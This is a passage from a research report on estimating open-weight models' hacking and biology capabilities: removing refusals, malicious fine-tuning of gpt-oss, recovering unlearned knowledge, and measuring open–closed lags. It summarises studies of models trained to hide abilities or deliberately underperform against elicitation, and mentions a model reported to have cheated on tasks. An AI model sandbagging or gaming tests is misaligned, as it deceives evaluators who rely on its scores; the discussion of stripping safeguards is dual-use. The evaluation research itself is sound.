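| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only GLM's gain on CyberGym was statistically significant, and a different result on a single task would have made it non-significant. The gain also didn't appear in outside providers' results for the same 120 tasks, where the official GLM solved 69 and the abliterated one 56. The providers used different test software and possibly different versions of the models. The official GLM's two results differ by 47 tasks, while the official and abliterated versions differ by at most 14 in either set of results. For these tests, using the same set-up for all the open models probably matters more than removing refusals.

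Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked for refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the official models and found none. The excerpts left out most of what the models wrote, so this is only weak evidence that the models did not refuse.

An earlier experiment shows how easily a refusal effect can be misdiagnosed. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) ran four open models and their uncensored versions on 30 small vulnerability-analysis tasks. With the uncensored versions, success rates rose from 0.7 to 14.0 per cent for Gemma 4 31B and from zero to 10.7 per cent for a smaller Gemma model, but fell from 5.3 to 2.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder. The abliterated Llama 3.1 could not follow the format for using its tools.

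Some difference besides the removal of refusals probably explains at least part of the uncensored Gemma models' improvement. The logs for the 31B model contain no refusals, and the uncensored models also did better on ordinary coding tasks, which models have no reason to refuse. The publisher of an uncensored model may have changed its training, compression or prompt format too, so evaluators would do better to start from the official weights and remove the refusals themselves.

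### Damage to general ability

Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other tasks, which would move it on both axes of the calibration curve. The damage from weight editing looks small on simple tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) edited six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. No score changed by more than 2.1 points.

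Removing refusals lowered scores more on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning problems. The edited model did worse in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of its original score. A model that originally scored 70 per cent would drop to between 49 and 67 per cent. The losses were possibly larger because small errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, whereas the MMLU questions required only a single letter. This is a guess, since the studies also used different models. If it is right, removing refusals should reduce a model's performance more on exploit development than on a knowledge quiz.

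Further training can damage a model's abilities more than weight editing does. Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered harmless trivia questions worse than the originals, by 10 to 30 points on a judge model's ratings, although the loss shrank as models got larger. Their weight-edited models answered about as well as the originals. When Hossain and colleagues chose training settings purely to maximise harmful compliance, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model will answer anything, but its answers are poor evidence of what the original could do. Hossain and colleagues therefore accepted only settings that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth, and still found an effective one for every model. Evaluators building a curve should set a similar limit, preferably a tighter one.

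Some side effects would not appear on an ordinary benchmark. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) studied a decision task on which the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions. Abliteration still made models from two families more optimistic. It also raised the models' stated confidence in one family and lowered it in the other.

Because of this damage, plotting an edited model's hacking score against the original model's general-capability index can be misleading. In the worked example, each index point was worth 0.101 logits on the hacking test. If editing lowers a model's index by five points and hurts its hacking in proportion, its hacking score falls by about 0.5 logits. An evaluator who plots that score against the original index will place it about 0.5 logits too low. Weak elicitation caused the same error in the earlier table, and it was enough to let the developer's suspicious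 score pass.

Evaluators should also run the general benchmarks, or at least a representative subset, on the edited model, because editing can lower its general ability. If they plot the model at its new index, a matching loss of hacking ability moves it down the same line and doesn't distort the fit. This correction fails if editing hurts hacking more than general ability. Evaluators can check by running both versions on hacking tasks that the original never refuses. A lower score for the edited version on those tasks is a sign of damage.

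### Ability that prompts cannot reach

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. A developer can also try to remove the knowledge itself, which researchers call unlearning. The model then answers dangerous questions incorrectly instead of refusing, so it appears to lack the knowledge.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether such knowledge is really gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved the model at eight stages of each, and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the hazardous biology knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal activity.

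The original model answered 70 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. The unlearning method with the best overall result reduced the score to 26 per cent. The best prompt attack recovered only two points, but the best tampering attack brought the score back to 66 per cent. Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, which suggests that it restored suppressed knowledge in the unlearned model rather than teaching it new material.

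Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from AISI on 60. One unlearning method resisted most of the fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model's ability to write fluently. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering gives evaluators a more cautious estimate of what a model might do under untried prompts. However, all their models came from one 8-billion-parameter model and the test measured recall, so it is unclear how far the result extends to large models or to practical skills such as hacking.

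A low score on the calibration curve is therefore poor evidence of inability when the model was only prompted, even if it never refused. Removing refusals would not fix this, because there may be none to remove, so the evaluator has to fine-tune the model on the subject.

### Which scores can enter a fit

| Kind of test | Refusals in these experiments | What to do before fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | Rare | Take the most probable answer option; fine-tune if the developer may have used unlearning |
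| Technical hacking tasks | None or occasional | Count refusals and retry; remove them if they persist |
| Hacking requests with a stated malicious purpose | Most requests, for GLM-5.2 | Remove refusals |
| Open-ended questions about weapons | Nearly all in some models, few in others | Remove refusals |
| Practical biology tasks | From none to all, depending on the task | Score each task separately; remove refusals where they occur |

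"Occasional" refusals need a strict definition. A refusal rate of 5 per cent can lower a model's score by up to five percentage points, which is 0.2 logits for a model that scores around 50 per cent. In the worked example, an error of about that size across all the open models was enough to cancel the flag. A rate of 1 per cent would be tolerable.

If a model rarely refuses, its official version is the better starting point, because editing could damage the model and would bring little benefit. For tests in the last three rows, evaluators have to accept that risk, and should report both versions' general capability scores alongside the dangerous-capability score.

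## Experiments that fine-tune a model for biology and hacking

A model that no longer refuses may still perform well below its potential if nobody has trained it for the task. OpenAI has published the most thorough attempt to provide that training. Before the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger one (here called gpt-oss) to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

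Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but this measure is of little use once an attacker has retrained the model. OpenAI wanted to know whether a retrained gpt-oss could reach the "High" level in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at that level can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

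### The assumed attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could do extensive further training on an existing model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

The attacker's budget for modifying the model is generous, roughly equal to what OpenAI spent on computing to train it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour.

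The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models, which few outside evaluators could match. Because gpt-oss had already had a lot of this training, they expected it to improve in the targeted areas without changing much in general ability.

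The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and after the researchers adjusted some settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They tested this anti-refusal version separately, which helps distinguish the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the later training.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols while using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, including high-school and university-level ones, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the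 final test.

### Results in biology

| Test | Experts' score | gpt-oss after training for the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, from about 0% before |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
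| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| Simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints |

The score changed most on the test most explicitly about weapons. The released model scored zero because it refused every question. After its refusals were removed and it was trained further, it scored above the expert baseline. A language model graded the answers against a written rubric, after OpenAI had checked its grades against a biosecurity expert's.

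The protocol tests are closer to practical laboratory work. Each of the 108 questions in ProtocolQA describes a procedure with a serious error and the disappointing result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. Wallace and colleagues had identified this skill as the furthest from expert level and built training data for it, but the model still scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. It also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from 52 protocols that experts had used themselves and that are not available online.

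SecureBio ran four further biology tests, including the 101 questions from its virology test that need no images, since gpt-oss can only read text. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3, and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. After also giving the fine-tuned model longer design tasks and probing it by hand, SecureBio still judged o3 more reliable overall.

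OpenAI's model card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues report slightly different results on the multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how. The card ranks o3 first, while the paper puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead, a lead too small to rank the two models. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released version, which may explain the difference.

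Wallace and colleagues also used more computation per question on the multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how. They had many copies of the model answer independently and took the most common answer, but the score did not improve. They attribute most of the gains in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser, so an evaluator who removes refusals and provides a browser may get much of the benefit without training the model on biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the original training data, and Wallace and colleagues think that training on the removed documents might raise the scores further.

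### Why hacking scores barely moved

The hacking-trained model scored three points below o3 on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a multi-step intrusion. Every model scored zero without help. The paper reports some successes with hints, whereas the model card reports none.

Removing refusals and letting the model browse, the two changes that helped most in biology, helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in these tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74 per cent of attempts, and it found information that advanced the task in only 4 per cent.

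Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues observed were weaknesses in working as an agent and had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, made poor use of hints, guessed at answers and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agent tasks, so it is unsurprising that training on a few hundred more challenges did not fix these problems.

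This explanation supports the idea behind the calibration curve. If a model hacks poorly because it is a weak agent in general, then an index of general capability, especially one weighted towards agent tasks, should predict its hacking score well. But the explanation rests on a review of failed attempts. A stronger test would be to improve the model's general agent skills without teaching it any security, then measure whether its hacking score rises.

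The training data might also have been inadequate. Wallace and colleagues had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real flaws unknown to the software's makers. Their agent set-up was also simple, without the specialised subagents and memory aids that other researchers have found useful. Pimpale and colleagues found that a better set-up nearly doubled an unchanged model's score on software tasks, which suggests that the simple set-up could matter more than the small training set.

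The scoring method could also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. If training raised the chance of success on a challenge from 20 to 30 per cent per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts would rise only from 93 to 99 per cent. Training that makes a model more reliable on challenges it can already sometimes solve would barely change this score, though it could matter a great deal to an attacker who gets only one try.

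### More attempts and other methods

Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the hacking score. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and they had it generate several possible next steps at each point and choose the best. They also tested repeated attempts. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

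To estimate how many attempts the model would need for a much higher score, they fitted the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p were 10 per cent, for example, solving 75 per cent of the challenges would take 14 attempts with an α of 1 and about 173 with an α of 0.5.

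According to the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. This may be optimistic, because the formula always approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase, but the model may be unable to solve some challenges with any number of attempts.

An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make hundreds of attempts. Against a live system, that many failures would probably alert the defenders. For a calibration curve, it is most important that open and closed models get the same number of attempts, since otherwise the residual will include the effect of the difference.

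### One strongly elicited model

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune these three or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. When a model refused, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers. To estimate what browsing would add to DeepSeek R1, they tested a commercial research product that seems to be built on it. They acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities.

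This was acceptable for OpenAI's purpose of finding out whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to the danger from open models. If competitors nearly match a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss without such fine-tuning themselves, they would probably do at least as well with it. On most of the biology tests, another open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and OpenAI released the model. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm as limited.

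An evaluator can't join the study's results into a calibration curve, because OpenAI strongly elicited the capabilities of only one model, gpt-oss, and used different methods for the others. In biology, the study also compares gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained not to refuse, which only OpenAI could supply.

Combining the gpt-oss result with weakly elicited scores can give a worse prediction than using weakly elicited scores alone. In the worked example with five invented models, the closed model's expected score was 71 per cent with complete elicitation and 59 per cent when all five were under-elicited by half a logit. If evaluators fully elicit only the least capable of the five and under-elicit the other four by half a logit, the line's slope falls from 0.101 to 0.081 and the expected score falls to about 53 per cent. The developer's suspicious score of 55 per cent is then slightly higher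 than expected.

Someone could easily make this mistake by adding the published gpt-oss score to ordinary test results for newer models. gpt-oss, which dates from August 2025, would sit near the bottom of a curve that included the open-weight models of late 2026.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method as outside reviewers. METR reviewed the procedure but did not repeat the training. It received an early draft, a description of the data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

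METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers combined and acted on 11.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, because the earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. If a retrained gpt-oss had passed ProtocolQA too, it might have counted as High. In response to the urgent recommendations, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, re-ran all the models, and added training data that resembled the test more closely. It also specified the assumed attacker's resources, reported results for the anti-refusal version of the model, and showed how scores changed with more computation.

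OpenAI only partly addressed METR's urgent recommendation for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. It first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR hopes OpenAI will open its thresholds to outside scrutiny.

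This concern affects OpenAI's conclusion about safety more than the test scores, since a calibration curve doesn't use the High label. It matters more for the curve that OpenAI declined a reviewer's suggestion to let the model choose the best of several attempts on every test. OpenAI expected little gain and had tried something similar on part of the hacking tests.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

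### Fine-tuning newer models

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that this testing should be a necessary step before any such release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model can do.

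Outside researchers have filled in a little of the picture. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, started with open models that no longer refused and trained them further in chemistry. They then measured how much of the gap to a stronger, unrestricted model the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (stronger model's score − score before)

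Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, closed about 39 per cent of the gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight chemical-weapons tasks. For example, if Llama had scored 20 and Claude 60, fine-tuning would have raised Llama's score to about 36. The gain grew with the amount of training data, and some other data worked better, so 39 per cent was not the maximum.

The model could therefore still improve a lot after its refusals were removed, whereas domain training had only a small effect on gpt-oss's hacking. The two studies differ in subject, model and method, so comparing them can't show which result is more typical. In the chemistry study, the training material came from a more capable model, so the open model probably learned new chemistry as well as making better use of what it already knew.

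Kaunismaa and colleagues also found that the grading method matters. When they inserted errors into good answers, a checklist of technical keywords caught 10.5 per cent of them, and a method that compared answers part by part caught 50.9 per cent. The comparison method agreed with human experts in 88 per cent of cases, the checklist in 75 per cent, and simply choosing the longer answer in 72 per cent. OpenAI used a different rubric for long biology answers, but it could also exaggerate a model's practical ability if it misses errors. Fine-tuning can make this worse by teaching a model to write answers that look expert.

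No one seems to have published a hacking study like the gpt-oss one on a newer open model. The best open models probably now avoid many of the clumsy failures that held gpt-oss back. Amazon (2026) reported scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of coding work by agents, when it published its open-weight model Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 63.3 per cent, Ergo 46.2, and GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released after gpt-oss, only 13.1.

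It is hard to tell whether hacking-specific training helps a better agent more. It might, because the agent's remaining failures would be more likely to come from gaps in security knowledge. Or the agent might already come close to its best performance without the training. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have more to gain than most models, since its developer, Moonshot, reportedly cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An evaluator could test this for one model by repeating OpenAI's comparison between the official, anti-refusal and hacking-trained versions.

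### Recovering ability that a model hides

Researchers need to know a model's full ability to measure how close fine-tuning gets to it. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. An experimenter can measure the full ability with the password, then fine-tune the model without it and measure how much of the hidden ability comes back.

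A few good demonstrations of a task were often enough to recover all of the model's hidden ability at it. Training on one hidden ability also tended to unlock others, even those behind different passwords. Similarly, Che and colleagues found that tampering restored almost all of the biology knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

Both results are encouraging for an evaluator building a calibration curve, but in both cases the researchers had hidden the ability themselves through further training. An ability that a model has never learned to use may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when a model can do something no human can demonstrate. Evaluators can easily find solutions to old hacking puzzles, but few people have the expertise to write good examples of difficult exploits or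 virology troubleshooting.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, just a way to recognise success, but it can only strengthen what the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on purpose in selected tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, yet still performed normally on related tasks. An evaluator who relied on reinforcement learning alone would have mistaken the models' low scores for their true ability.

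Jang and colleagues also found that current leading models can reason explicitly about holding back in this way if they have enough information about their training. This is far from showing that any released model does so, but it is a reason to use demonstrations and reinforcement learning together, because a model that never tries the right approach may learn it from examples.

For hacking, OpenAI used both reinforcement learning and training on a stronger model's solutions, and neither raised gpt-oss's score much. There was no particular reason to suspect that gpt-oss had hidden abilities, and the agreement between the two methods makes a large hidden hacking ability less likely. In biology, where gpt-oss refused heavily and OpenAI had filtered the training data, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

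### What strong elicitation costs

Basic fine-tuning is cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of harmful training, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers from Brown University, the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere spent less than $500 on computing for the fine-tuning experiment in their April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a much larger model.

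An inexpensive fine-tuning run may not bring out everything a model can do. Casper and colleagues note that the result can depend heavily on the training data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the algorithm, and that trying every combination is too expensive. They also say it is unclear whether collecting suitable data is a serious obstacle for attackers. It probably is for a small evaluation team. Wallace and colleagues had access to biology questions written with specialists, internal datasets from earlier OpenAI projects, and coworkers who knew which settings worked best, but they still list the size and coverage of their data as a limitation.

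Spending more on further training can also teach a model new skills instead of revealing what it can already do, and no test score marks the boundary between the two. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions exclude, for example, a biology company that extensively retrains gpt-oss and then releases the improved weights. "Full elicitation" is therefore meaningful only for a stated budget of money, data and skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes rigorously estimating a modified model's worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem.

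A calibration curve does not need to show each open model's absolute worst case if all the open models on it receive the same treatment, and that treatment is at least as thorough as good testing by a closed model's developer. Evaluators could fix one budget, use the same kinds of training data and tools, and report how each score changed as they spent more. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model can do.

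The gpt-oss study gives a rough idea of the error that would remain. After the model's extensive training, each of the other hacking methods might still have raised its score by up to four percentage points. Four points equal 0.16 logits for a model that scores 50 per cent and 0.23 logits for one that scores 20 per cent. In the worked example, an error of about 0.21 logits across all the open models was enough to cancel the flag. Even evaluators with OpenAI's resources could therefore miss a shortfall of 16 points in a developer's reported score.

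## Measured gaps between open and closed models on hacking and biology tests

Strong elicitation brings the curve for open models closer to their real capabilities, but it can't show whether closed models lie on the same curve. Several organisations have provided some evidence on this by testing open and closed models side by side and estimating how far behind the open ones are.

### The equal-lag test

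A lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. If open and closed models share one calibration curve, an open model that matches a six-month-old closed model in general capability should also match it on a hacking test. Its general lag and its hacking lag should then both be six months.

If the hacking lag is longer than the general lag, the open model hacks worse than closed models of equal general capability, and the transfer offset c is positive. If the hacking lag is shorter, c is negative. A rough conversion is

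c ≈ b × r × (hacking lag − general lag)

Here b is the slope of the curve in logits per index point, and r is the number of index points the best closed models gain each month. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.2, a gain of about one point a month. With the slope of 0.101 from the worked example, a two-month difference between the lags implies an offset of about 0.2 logits. An offset of −0.21 was enough to cancel the flag in that example, so evaluators need to know the difference between the lags to within about two months.

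A positive offset c can let a weakly tested closed model pass, while a negative one can make a properly tested model look suspicious.

The test works best when the same closed models lead in both general capability and hacking. A single closed model that is unusually good at hacking, as Claude Mythos Preview may have been in April 2026, can change the hacking lag even if most closed models still lie on the shared curve.

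### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It therefore trailed closed models by about six months in overall capability and about four months in hacking. This makes it slightly better at hacking than its overall capability would predict if open and closed models followed the same curve.

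The difference is small. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 an index of 153.7 and Opus 4.6 an index of 155.3, with uncertainty ranges that mostly overlap. That 1.6-point gap equals about 0.16 logits at the slope in the worked example.

CAISI's two scales also seem to share some data. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks, and its report describes 15 capability benchmarks, four of which test hacking. If these are the same 15, the hacking results pull the general lag towards the hacking lag. Leaving out the hacking benchmarks might put GLM-5.2 a little further above the curve.

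AISI measured different lags on two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, the easiest meant for someone with a technical background but little security experience and the hardest for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty, a lag of four months. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months.

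Opus 4.5 has an index of 149.9. If GLM-5.2 equals GPT-5.2 in general capability, as CAISI found, GLM-5.2 is 1.6 index points above a shared curve on the short tasks and 3.8 points below it on the network. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

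Open models with similar scores on general benchmarks can still differ at hacking. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within about two percentage points of GLM-5.2 on all seven benchmarks in software, science and mathematics. But CAISI estimated its score on a set of difficult hacking challenges at 32 per cent, against 39 for GLM-5.2, a difference of 0.3 logits. AISI found a bigger difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks and did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network, so it was at least one closed model behind GLM-5.2 on both.

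Two open models with almost the same general scores can therefore differ in hacking by more than the offset that the equal-lag test is meant to detect. This makes the larger scatter in the worked example, 0.3 logits, look more realistic for hacking than the smaller one, and the larger scatter was enough to cancel the flag.

### How token budgets change the result

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text, typically words or parts of words) a model may process on each task. For its short tasks, AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. It repeated the comparison with a limit of 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The lag on short tasks was therefore the same with a limit 20 times as large.

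On the simulated network, the token budget did affect the measured lag. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run and recorded each model's progress as it used them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled while Opus 4.6 continued. An evaluator who stopped the runs around that point would have matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and reported a lag of four months. At the full budget, the closest match was Opus 4.5, and the lag was almost seven months.

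A low token limit can therefore hide a real difference between open and closed models. It would also flatten a calibration curve, because the strongest models lose the most when a run ends early. Evaluators should report results at several token limits, just as they should report them at several levels of spending on fine-tuning.

The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, an attacker could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or seven billion from DeepSeek. More tokens may not help a model that has stalled, but the same money would buy about 70 separate DeepSeek attempts.

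Organisations also count usage differently. On its set of hacking challenges, CAISI limited models to a million weighted tokens. Output tokens counted in full, new input tokens at 23 per cent, and all input tokens at a further 2 per cent. A model that writes long chains of reasoning uses up this budget sooner than one that mostly reads. For ExploitBench, CAISI set a limit of 300 messages of any length. To check a developer's figure, an evaluator would want to base the open models' budgets on the developer's limit, since an equal-cost comparison shows what attackers can afford instead.

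### Kimi K3 and the top of the range

In their July 2026 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

The gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders is 1.9 logits. Open models may fall below a shared curve, or the curve may be steeper than the worked example assumes. At the worked example's invented slope, the gap would equal about 19 index points, more than twice the average general gap between open and closed models, which Epoch AI put at eight points that May. A slope of about 0.24 would explain the whole difference even if open models were on the same curve as closed ones, and that is only slightly steeper than the 0.21 Epoch AI found for ARC-AGI. Evaluators would need ExploitBench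 scores from open models at several levels of general capability to tell the two explanations apart.

The size of the gap also depends on whether partial credit counts, as it does in the score of 32 per cent. Kimi K3 completed no exploits, while the best closed models averaged 20 out of 41, so the gap in complete exploits can't be expressed as a finite number of logits. This makes a curve for partial credit much easier to fit.

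On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models in earlier tests finished it in six and seven.

The joint assessment covered only hacking, so it cannot on its own establish Kimi K3's general lag. Its estimate of where Kimi K3 falls on CAISI's hacking scale is also less certain than the estimates for the other models, because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot was hosting the model forced the evaluators to be selective about tests.

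### GLM-5.3 and a fault in the test software

GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it on ExploitBench. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes a set-up problem that nearly invalidated the comparison. GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with its predecessor's 2.80. The logs showed that it had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks.

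The institute then changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it sends earlier reasoning back to the model at each turn. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, above Claude Opus 4.8's 5.22, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The institute couldn't say how much each setting had contributed.

GLM-5.3's score rose from 3.8 to 52.1 per cent of the maximum, without any fine-tuning or removal of refusals. That change of 3.3 logits is more than ten times the offset that would matter in the worked example. The institute caught the error because the new model had scored worse than the old one. A fault that halved every open model's score would have been harder to notice.

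Smaller differences remain even between competent evaluations. GLM-5.2 has four published ExploitBench scores:

| Evaluation | GLM-5.2's score |
|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% |
| CAISI | 21.4% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24% |

They span 0.4 logits from lowest to highest. A calibration curve that used open models' scores from one evaluator and a closed model's score from another could show an offset of this size where none exists. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points based on the best of three attempts per task, whereas Japan's institute allowed only one attempt.

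In the corrected result, GLM-5.3 reached ExploitBench's highest level on eight tasks and ran code of its choosing on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one task. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released only a month apart, so a curve for the highest level fitted in July would have been out of date by September.

### One model, three hacking lags

| Kind of hacking | Closed model or models at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.3 |
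|---|---|---|
| Building complete exploits | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 months |
| Combined index of hacking benchmarks | The leading closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 8 months |

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) liken GLM-5.3 to their company's Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and its post criticises the release, so it has some interest in stressing the model's power. But other results also suggest that the model is powerful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

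The middle figure comes from Barry. The longest lag, eight months, comes from the security company Irregular, which gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open model, and it followed a progression that Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2. Later closed models showed the same progression, so the match to GPT-5.2 is loose and eight months is best read as an upper estimate.

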